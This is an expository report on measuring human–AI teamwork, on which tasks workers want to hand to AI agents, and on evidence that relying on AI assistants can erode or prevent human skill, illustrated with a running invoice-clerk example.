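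Results with simulated users were less favourable. A GPT-4o agent that could consult a simulated user finished 75% of its trip plans within the step limit, compared with 87% when it worked alone, though the finished plans were better. On data analysis, the same agent's average score fell from 0.41 to 0.31. The researchers did not have people do the tasks without an agent, so the study shows gains over the agent alone but cannot show whether the pair does better than a person alone.

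Simulated users are popular because they are cheap, and several methods for training agents to ask questions and infer aims depend on them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated users stand in for people. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, where a language model normally plays that role. They then compared these people with 31 language models playing the customer with the same agent.

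For each kind of behaviour, such as giving an order number at the start, the similarity score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the model does it and H how often people do. If models did it in 60% of conversations and people in 40%, the score would be 80. The researchers averaged such scores into four measures of behaviour, and added one for whether the agent succeeded at similar rates and one for whether the model rated the agent as people did. The overall index is the average of the six. The best model scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

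The simulated customers were too cooperative. They supplied all the information early, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course after an agent's mistake where people would have objected, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave higher ratings, with GPT-5.1's overall scores for the agent too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so better models may not fix this. The people in the study were paid to act out somebody else's request, and a customer who has really lost a suitcase would probably be even less patient.

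### CollabSkill

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure how human–agent teams perform on professional work. The researchers recruited 93 US workers, with an average of almost ten years' experience, through the freelancing site Upwork. Each worked on tasks from their own occupation, such as building a spreadsheet or preparing a legal document, with a randomly assigned agent for each task. Workers earned $20 per task. The 386 sessions covered 165 tasks in 10 of the 20 sectors in the US government's occupational database.

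An AI agent wrote a 100-point marking scheme for each task, with 40 points for correctness and the rest for completeness, following the instructions and technical quality. Two AI agents, including the one that had written the scheme, marked the work, and the score was the average of their marks. Shao and colleagues then split each score into three parts:

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + noise

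Separating the agent's contribution from the person's matters because a simple average can overrate an agent that had better partners. Suppose Ana scores 85 with agent A and 80 with agent B, while Ben uses only B and scores 65. The averages are 85 for A and 72.5 for B. But Ana's scores suggest that A is only 5 points better. Ben scored 15 points lower than Ana with the same agent, which suggests that the rest of the gap comes from him. The method works as long as enough workers have used more than one agent.

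The calculation starts with an uncertain estimate for every worker and agent and updates them after each session. For the first session of a new pair, the agent's estimate m_A changes to

m_A + σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_W² + β²) × (score − m_A − m_W)

where m_W is the worker's estimate, σ_A² and σ_W² are the uncertainties of the two estimates, and β² is the amount of noise. An unexpectedly good result raises both estimates, and the less certain one moves more. An agent's published score is its estimate minus three times its remaining uncertainty, so that an agent can't rank first on a few lucky sessions.

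| Agent | Score with workers | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Manus | 71.2 | not tested |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order within each is meaningful. Shao and colleagues also tested three of the agents alone, and their order was reversed. The gaps in the second column are small, and Gemini CLI came last of the three on GDPval, another test of professional tasks, so its first place when working alone may be luck. The reversal between Codex and Claude Code is more convincing, because Codex also scored higher on all three outside benchmarks that the paper cites. Claude Cowork and Claude Code run on the same model, but Cowork has a graphical interface for people who don't program. Its higher score suggests that the interface matters too, an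 effect that can't be measured by testing an agent alone.

Two calculations differ on how certain the ranking is. Under the skill model, the probability that Claude Cowork is really better than Claude Code is above 99.9%. When the researchers drew new samples from their sessions and reran the ranking, Cowork came first in only 71% of 10,000 rounds. The second figure is safer to rely on because it requires fewer assumptions about the noise. The skill model also has no term for a worker who suits one agent particularly well.

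Teams whose worker was in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while teams whose worker was in the bottom quarter did so in 27%. This contrast is partly circular because the skill estimates come from the same sessions, about four per worker, so a lucky worker would look skilled and also win more comparisons. On average, adding a person seems to have made little difference, since the mean session score of 78.6 was within the range of the three agents' scores alone.

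Sessions in which the worker told the agent who the result was for averaged 84.7 points, compared with 68.1 for the others, while the number of messages had no clear relation to the score. Better workers may be more likely to name the audience and may also score higher for other reasons, so telling everyone to name it might not raise scores by nearly as much.

The automated marking is a weak point. On 135 pieces of work from GDPval, its scores correlated at 0.66 with scores from that benchmark's official marking schemes, or 0.72 without three outliers. The markers were Gemini CLI and Claude Code, two of the five agents being ranked. Workers on Upwork may not resemble employees who use one agent every day. All five agents ran on models that their makers have since replaced, so the specific ranking is out of date. The method is more durable, as is the warning that a ranking of agents working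 alone may change once people use them.

### Should human–AI teams be the standard test?

Some researchers want tests like these to become the normal way to judge progress in AI. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, whom Shao and colleagues cite, call them *centaur evaluations*, after the half-human, half-horse creature. Supporters argue that developers improve whatever the leading benchmarks measure, so companies will build replacements for people if benchmarks test only whether an AI can do a task alone. Measuring how much a person can achieve with the AI would give companies a reason to build agents that ask good questions, explain their work and accept corrections. Economists add that technology tends to be better for wages when it makes workers more productive than when it replaces them.

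Testing agents together with people is expensive. An automated benchmark can test a new model overnight, whereas CollabSkill's sessions cost about $7,700 in task payments, not counting recruitment and the researchers' time, and yielded an uncertain ranking of five agents. People also differ from one another, learn during a study and get tired, so a team test needs many sessions to detect a small difference. Developers could limit the expense by testing every version of a model on its own, using simulated users to compare designs, and bringing in real people before a release. They would need to allow for the fact that simulated users make everything look easier than it is with real people.

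A more fundamental objection is that people may have less to contribute as agents improve. Suppose the agent is 99% accurate, Mara is still 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. She is right and the agent wrong on only 0.8% of invoices, so even if she always knew whose answer to trust, she could raise accuracy by no more than 0.8 percentage points. To improve on the agent at all, she would have to choose the correct answer in more than 96% of their disagreements. A benchmark that assumed people were useful here would mostly measure how much they hindered the agent.

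But that is a reason to measure the human contribution rather than assume it either way. The contribution may last longest where the person knows something that no record contains, or where the person's own wishes decide what counts as a good result. A proper test compares people working alone, agents working alone and the two working together. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that studies of generative AI tend to omit the AI-only group. Without that group, an agent that did all the work would look like an excellent partner. *Collaborative Gym* and CollabSkill omitted the human-only group.

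Mara's employer could run a small version with invoices whose correct treatment it already knows. Mara would write down her answer, see the agent's and then make a final decision. This would show how accurate Mara is alone, how accurate the agent is alone and how accurate they are together, as well as which of them was right in each disagreement. But if the two disagreed on 11% of invoices, 300 invoices would take her 25 hours at five minutes each and produce only 33 disagreements. That is too few to tell reliably whether she picks the right side 73% of the time or 85%.

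## Which work people want to keep

Mara's employer could know exactly how accurate she and the agent are and still not know which work she would rather keep. Suppose she enjoys arguing with suppliers on the phone and dislikes matching delivery notes to orders. If the agent is slightly better at both, a division based only on results gives it both and leaves her to check its output. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, warn that AI may take over tasks people enjoy and leave people checking its work, which they may like less. They quote Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who asked in 1973 whether organisations should deliberately sacrifice some efficiency to make work more rewarding.

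### Should the worker's wishes count?

The simplest reason to count Mara's wishes is that she spends much of her life at work. A duller job makes her life worse, and a calculation that leaves this out treats the harm as zero. Her wishes can also be evidence about how to do the work well. She may want to keep the phone calls because suppliers admit things on the phone that they would never put in an email. Her employer can test that claim by comparing how disputes turn out with and without calls. Even if the calls make no difference to the result, her enjoyment is a reason to let her keep them.

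An employer also has selfish reasons to listen. Collins and colleagues point out that enjoyment can affect how well people work, and a worker who keeps getting unpleasant tasks may leave. But an employer can reply that it pays Mara to do what the company needs and can pay her extra for dull work. Reserving pleasant work for staff also puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors give every task to whichever person or agent does it most cheaply. Mara's colleagues may object too, because one of them will have to do any disliked work that she gives up and the agent can't do.

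A customer gains little from Mara's enjoyment and may lose from her mistakes. If a hospital let a doctor read scans because the doctor enjoyed it, even though its software read them more accurately, a patient would have a strong complaint. Some customers prefer to deal with a person, which supports letting Mara keep the work. Otherwise, the case for following her wishes is strongest when she does the work about as well as the agent or when mistakes do little harm, and it is weak when a mistake would hurt someone who had no say in the choice.

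### What workers want to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks between January and May 2025, and published the answers as a database called WORKBank. The tasks, all of which people can do on a computer, come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. They then considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job. After that, they rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely) how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do all of it.

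Shao and colleagues count an average rating above 3 as a positive attitude, and 46.1% of tasks met that threshold. Strongly positive or negative averages were much rarer, with 7.1% of tasks at 4 or more and 6.2% at 2 or less. An average near 3 can also hide disagreement. If half of all buyers gave invoice matching a 5 and the other half gave it a 1, the task would average 3 even though no buyer gave it that rating.

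Among people who rated a task 3 or more, the most common reason for wanting to hand it over was to free time for more valuable work (69.4% of cases). Repetitiveness and the hope of better quality each came up in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. People were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared losing their job (−0.22), though both correlations are weak. In arts, design and media, the average rating was positive for only 17.1% of tasks. One participant there wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but with "no content creation".

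The survey also introduced the *Human Agency Scale*, which grades tasks by how much human involvement they need:

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None: the agent handles the task by itself |
| H2 | Minimal input, which helps the agent do its best |
| H3 | Equal partner, with the pair doing better than either alone |
| H4 | Input that the agent needs to complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the agent can't function |

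Shao and colleagues' five-level scale starts from the person, whereas older scales of automation start from what the machine does. They stress that a higher level isn't better in itself. They associate H1 and H2 with automation and H3 to H5 with augmentation. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. It assumes that people and AI do better together than either does alone, which many experiments have failed to find.

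Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human agency than the experts did on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower one on the remaining quarter. The workers' level was two steps higher on 16.4% of tasks, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Shao and colleagues conclude that workers want more agency than the technology requires. They expect this to cause friction as agents improve.

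The question asked how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively", so a worker who distrusts AI might answer H4 without wanting to stay involved. About 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI at work. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared that it would replace them. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore be a disagreement about what agents can do.

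### Four zones, and what has changed since 2025

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by combining the workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of feasibility. The examples here come from Mara's office.

| | Agents can do it | Agents can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want to hand it over | *Green light*: paying invoices that match | *R&D opportunity*: tracing part-deliveries through three incompatible systems |
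| Workers want to keep it | *Red light*: writing the complaint letters she wants to practise | *Low priority*: calming an angry supplier whose parts the factory needs |

Workers' wishes and feasibility were only weakly correlated (0.17). To see where investment was going, the researchers used a language model to match the tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a Californian investor. They found that 41.0% of the matches were in the two zones where workers didn't want automation, and called this a mismatch. But the average number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between zones, which suggests that investors were ignoring workers' wishes rather than going against them.

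The feasibility ratings are the most dated part of WORKBank. Experts made them in early 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about 50 minutes. Even then, the experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an idea of the change since. It reports how often AI agents complete remote-work projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

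As agents improve, tasks move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Some enter the green-light zone, which suits everyone. But the low-priority tasks enter the red-light zone, so unless workers change their minds, employers will be able to automate more and more of the work that workers want to keep. A survey repeated today would probably find many more such conflicts than Shao and colleagues did.

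People's willingness to hand over a task is little evidence that agents can do it reliably. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts at everyday tasks in ShellBench, a test described in UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. In one task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. Many people would gladly hand their bills over to an agent, but they would still need to check the payments.

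### Testing agents on unwanted work

A benchmark built from workers' wishes could influence which tasks developers train agents to do. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used WORKBank to build one, *JobBench*, which has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. They contrast it with GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, which selects tasks for their economic value. One GDPval task for reporters is to edit a story from a ready-made packet of sources. The reporters in WORKBank most wanted to hand over fact-checking, so in JobBench the agent must work out which communities exceeded safety thresholds, using several years of water-quality data and government guidance.

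Each task has an average of 36 yes-or-no criteria, which Li and colleagues group into chains called rubrics. An agent earns a rubric's weight only by meeting every criterion in the chain. Its score on a task is

s = (w₁z₁ + … + w_n z_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

where w_r is the weight of rubric *r*, and z_r is 1 if the agent met all its criteria and 0 otherwise. If one of Mara's disputes were a JobBench task, a rubric might require the agent to find the current contract and then calculate the overcharge from it. An agent that reached the right sum from an expired contract would get nothing for that rubric.

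When JobBench came out in May 2026, the best score on its harder half was 45.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%. By July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 54.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 48.4%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The record has probably risen again, since Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) describes two newer models as the company's most capable yet.

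Small differences between these scores mean little. GPT-5.5 scored 42.7% in Li and colleagues' own tests but 38.3% in the July list, and testers don't all use the same set-up. *WorkGenesis* (2026), for example, ran JobBench with different agent software and different AI judges. Scores for single occupations are even less certain. On JobBench's website, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% for purchasing agents (human buyers like Mara) and GPT-5.4 scored 25%, although GPT-5.4 scored higher overall. The harder half contains fewer than two tasks per occupation on average, so luck could explain much of that gap.

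Li and colleagues say that JobBench favours enhancing workers over replacing them, but its design only partly supports this. The researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages from among those whose workers wanted automation, so economic value still influenced the selection. They also dropped any task on which the agents' repeated attempts, taken together, passed 90% or less of the rubrics. This removes faulty tasks, but also unwanted work that was still far beyond the agents of early 2026. A high score shows that an agent can do tedious work, but not that anyone's job improved, since an employer may respond by hiring fewer people. Developers have noticed the benchmark. Meta cited it when launching Muse Spark 1.1, according to ACTION's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*.

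### How much accuracy people will give up

Neither WORKBank nor JobBench shows how much a worker's enjoyment should weigh against a worse result. Collins and colleagues measured how people make that trade-off for someone else. They asked 200 Americans to play a manager who assigns projects either to an AI or to a human worker. For each project, participants saw how much more or less accurate the human would be, by up to 35 percentage points. They also saw how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each participant made 63 decisions. The researchers then fitted this model to the choices:

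p(human) = σ(α + β_acc × accuracy difference + β_enj × enjoyment)

As before, σ is the logistic function, and α is a general leaning towards the human or the AI. The ratio β_acc/β_enj is the number of points of enjoyment it takes to offset one point of accuracy. In a second experiment, 600 other people made the same kind of decision about projects labelled as low, medium or high stakes.

| Stakes | Points of enjoyment per point of accuracy |
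|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 |
| Low | 2.96 |
| Medium | 4.03 |
| High | 6.11 |

If the agent were 10 points more accurate than Mara at disputes, it would take about 35 points of extra enjoyment to offset the difference, or 61 if the stakes were high. Participants also cared more about sparing a worker an unpleasant project than about giving them a pleasant one. When the stakes were not stated, they treated one point of accuracy as equal to 3.01 points of enjoyment for projects the worker would enjoy less than usual, and 4.05 points for projects the worker would enjoy more.

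The figure of 3.46 has no meaning outside this experiment, because the size of a point of enjoyment is arbitrary. If the scale had run from −10 to 10, the same attitudes might have produced a rate of about 0.35. The rate's increase with the stakes is more informative, since the scale stayed the same. The setting probably encouraged people to be generous, because they saw enjoyment next to accuracy and lost nothing when a project went badly. Real managers rarely know either number, and they deal with the same workers from week to week, whereas these participants had a different imaginary worker each time.

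Collins and colleagues put the same decisions to 21 language models, 40 times each. Most models also gave enjoyment some weight, but how much varied widely, even within one developer's family of models. When the stakes were not stated, 13 of the 21 differed significantly from people, and eight of those gave enjoyment less weight. Stating the stakes changed the weight models gave to enjoyment much more than it did for people. At low stakes, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always favoured the more accurate worker at high stakes.

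This matters if Mara's employer lets software assign the work. The same dispute could go to her or to the agent, depending on which model the vendor uses and whether someone has labelled the dispute high stakes. With some models, a cautious manager who puts that label on every payment would unintentionally prevent the software from factoring in her enjoyment of the work.

### What stated wishes leave out

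Workers may want to keep a task because they fear losing their job. If Mara objects to automating invoice matching for this reason, a credible promise that she will keep her job would be a better response than leaving her the task. It would address her fear and let the agent do the dull work. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have hidden their views because they worried about job security or surveillance. An employer that runs its own survey can expect more of this, because its staff know who will read the answers.

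What people want to keep also changes with experience. WORKBank's participants may not have known what agents could already do in early 2025, and using one could change their minds in either direction. The experienced Claude Code users who switched to automatic approval may have become more eager to delegate. But Mara might hand over the matching and then realise that doing it was how she noticed which suppliers were getting careless.

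The survey asked workers about tasks one at a time, not about the whole job that would remain after automation. Someone might gladly give up each of ten easy tasks and then dislike a day spent only on disputes. The most popular reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work, but employers usually decide what fills that time.

People who want to keep or hand over work often don't bear all the consequences. Mara might like the agent to approve new bank accounts because the phone calls bore her, but her employer would lose the money if a fraudster got through. Her suppliers would also be affected by a change in who handles their invoices, and nobody asked them. Wishes to hand work over therefore need as much scrutiny as wishes to keep it. People's wishes are a better guide at home, where they live with the results of their own choices, such as eating the groceries they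 let an agent order. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes how OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people on what they wanted an AI assistant to help with, and had about 100 users write test tasks and marking schemes. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% on the resulting test and GPT-6 Astra scored 80%.

Within a company, an employee's wish to keep certain work is easier to discuss once someone has estimated what it costs. Mara's time costs $36 an hour, and a dispute takes her about an hour. If she handles two a week that the agent could have handled equally well for a few cents, her employer pays roughly $72 a week for her to keep them. The employer can compare that with the cost of recruiting another buyer if she leaves, or ask whether she would rather have the money. If the agent is more accurate, the employer has to add the cost of her extra mistakes, though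 suppliers may bear some of that cost.

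## What delegation does to human skill

The two disputes a week that Mara keeps cost her employer about $72, but that estimate leaves out the practice they give her. She gets no practice from the work she hands over, so after a year in which the agent has processed most of the invoices, she may be worse at processing them herself and at noticing the agent's mistakes.

An employer therefore has three things to measure: how well Mara works with the agent, how well she would work without it, and how many of its mistakes she catches. Only the first is visible every day, and it can improve while the other two get worse.

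Mara's checking can also fail without any loss of skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that included one management problem chosen to be too hard for the AI. People who used the AI were 19% less likely to solve the problem than those who didn't. The AI had led them to a wrong answer, though they had not forgotten anything during the experiment. If she starts missing errors, her employer needs to know whether she can no longer recognise them or has stopped looking, because more training would help only in the first case.

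### Deskilling, never-skilling and Bainbridge's argument

*Deskilling* means losing a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling*, a term Yuhe Ke and colleagues use in a 2026 article on medical education, means never acquiring it. Mara, who learned the job by hand, risks deskilling, while a buyer who joins next year and never matches an invoice to an order risks never-skilling.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument about deskilling in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally, because something unusual has happened. But operators keep that skill by running the plant, so automation removes the practice they need in order to take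 over.

Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant may cope well because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will lack that experience. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies this research to generative AI and warns that people without enough support can become overloaded trying to understand a system's output and find its errors.

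A loss of skill can cancel the savings from delegation. When Mara's quick check caught half of the agent's errors, the checked route cost $4.10 per invoice. If she comes to catch only a quarter, 4.5% of invoices still contain an error after her check, and the cost is

0.10 + 1.00 + 0.045 × 100 = $5.60

Doing everything by hand cost $5.00. The check is the cheaper arrangement only while she catches at least 35% of the errors.

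Her employer could easily miss the change, because it doesn't see the errors that nobody catches and Mara's own work may have got worse too. If her error rate by hand has risen from 2% to 3%, working by hand now costs $6.00, so the checked route still looks better at $5.60. Routing is less sensitive to lost skill because Mara handles only a fifth of the invoices. If her error rate on those doubled from 4% to 8%, the cost would rise from $2.30 to $3.10.

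### Experiments with people who are learning

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., PNAS, 2025) reports the largest classroom experiment, run at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers divided about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students, into three groups. In each of four sessions, students practised maths problems and then took an exam, without help, on similar problems. One group practised with only notes and a textbook, and another had a plain GPT-4 chatbot. The third had a GPT-4 tutor that was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not answers.

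During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the tutor group 127% higher. On the exam, the textbook group averaged 32 out of 100. The chatbot group scored about five points (17%) lower, and the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. Students with the chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and students with the tutor wrongly believed they had done better.

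Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students asked the chatbot for solutions instead of working them out, not that it taught them its mistakes. Their reason is that, although only 51% of the chatbot's answers were correct, students did not do clearly worse on exam problems that matched the ones where it made the most reasoning errors. The tutor had the correct answers and also withheld answers from students, so the experiment can't show how much each feature protected its users.

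In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and a random half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to the *Nature* news report *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check an agent's code.

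The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The median participant in the AI group ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three in the other group. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned by fixing its errors. They watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six styles of use.

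| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

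The table is suggestive at best, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own style. Someone who asks about concepts may be a better or more curious programmer to begin with. The comparison between the two randomly assigned halves is stronger evidence, but it covers only one library, one hour and people who didn't need to learn the library for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less involvement from the user.

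*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. Participants could skip any question without penalty.

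| Trial | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. In all, it excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second trial fixed this problem by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second trial could be due to chance.

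A skipped question counts as unsolved, so in each trial extra skipping could explain up to about half of the gap. Some participants may have been able to solve the problems but unwilling to try. Since payment did not depend on correct answers, they had less reason to persist than an employee would. In the second trial, participants chose how to use the AI, as the programmers had. Those who said they had mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints.

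*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to influence how much people relied on AI by changing how many points they needed to use it. The researchers analysed 124 people who arranged six objects according to a set of rules. During the middle part of the experiment, some could spend points to learn where one object belonged from a simulated AI that was always right. This took a small number of points for one group and a larger number for another. By the end, people without AI had improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute and people who needed fewer points for AI help had improved by 1.32, but this difference is weak evidence because it passed only a lenient statistical test. The groups were equally accurate at the end, although people who had needed fewer points for AI help were slower.

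People who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help tended to improve more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because more motivated people may both work longer and learn more. The experiment also suggests that assisted work is a poor measure of skill. When Wu and colleagues used results from the middle part to predict how people would do alone, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for the rest.

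### Whether experienced workers lose skill

Most of the people in these experiments were learning or practising a skill, so the results bear more on never-skilling than on Mara. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

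In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Lost skill may not have caused the whole decline. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection, so something else may have changed at the centres. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked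 faster, but the study has no record of how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the software.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a longer study by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, found no such fall. It followed a hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023, with detection software in half of the examination rooms, and compared 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without software, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. The study excluded examinations by novices, so it did not test for never-skilling.

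*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without software. The letter suggests a different problem, that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be a fault in the doctors' work with the AI, and a measure of whether they find any adenoma would not detect it. Similarly, an agent could help Mara catch many small price differences while she overlooks a forged letter about a bank account.

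Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team observed accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than ten years. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers only one group of workers, but they had relied on the system for far longer than any of the experiments lasted.

### Why some people keep what they learned with AI

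Customer support workers at one company seem to have learned from an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. In a study of 5,172 workers, access to the assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among new and less skilled workers. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during unexpected outages, people who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who never had.

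Workers who received the assistant were already somewhat better beforehand, so comparing them only with other workers could mislead. More convincingly, they also did better during outages than they had before getting the assistant. Outages are still a rougher test than a randomised trial, and this was one kind of work at one company. The best workers gained little, perhaps because the assistant had learned its suggestions from people like them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI disrupted the work of top customer-service staff.

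AI can also help people learn mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. People with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, and about as much as those with the tutors' hints.

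*Verified, not generated* (2026) explains the mixed results partly by the AI's reliability. In its account, AI helps weaker users when it supplies expertise they lack or gives reliably good output, and harms people who have to judge which of its answers to accept. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the AI in Liu and colleagues' fraction trials had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

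Tsipursky suggests that the difference depends on what people do with the advice. A support worker edits a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts, and soon handles a similar case, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. This hypothesis fits more of the evidence, including the better results of people who asked for hints, but no experiment has directly compared the two situations. The tasks also differ, since a support worker can remember a good answer to a common question, but a student has to learn a method that works on new problems.

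If Tsipursky is right, Mara learns little from an agent that finishes invoices by itself, because she doesn't see the case, choose a response or find out how the supplier reacted. She would learn more from an agent that drafts a letter for her to edit and later shows her the supplier's reply. All the AI systems in these studies gave answers, suggestions or warnings to a person who was still doing the work, so the results don't directly measure what happens when an agent takes over the whole task.

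It is also unclear whether harm would build up over months. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference between short and long interventions, or between older and newer models. This is only weak evidence that intervention length doesn't matter, because such comparisons can easily miss a real difference.

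### Ways to preserve skill

Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers behind the Polish colonoscopy study, told *Nature* that there is no established solution to deskilling. For learners, the best-tested remedy is to give hints and withhold answers. Bastani and colleagues' tutor avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks. Leaving people to work out good habits for themselves seems less reliable. In *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers’ AI Readiness*, trainee teachers who used AI without guidance ended up worse at designing lessons than a control group, although the groups were not randomly assigned. Hints suit a new buyer in training, but they would defeat the purpose of an agent that Mara uses to save time.

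Wu and colleagues recommend interfaces that encourage people to try first or that delay the AI's help. Their own evidence is only a correlation between working alone for longer and improving more. With such an interface, Mara would decide how to handle an overcharge before seeing the agent's proposal, which takes longer than just reading it.

Regular practice without the machine is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or else practice on a simulator. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration likewise recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot after some came to rely on it too much.

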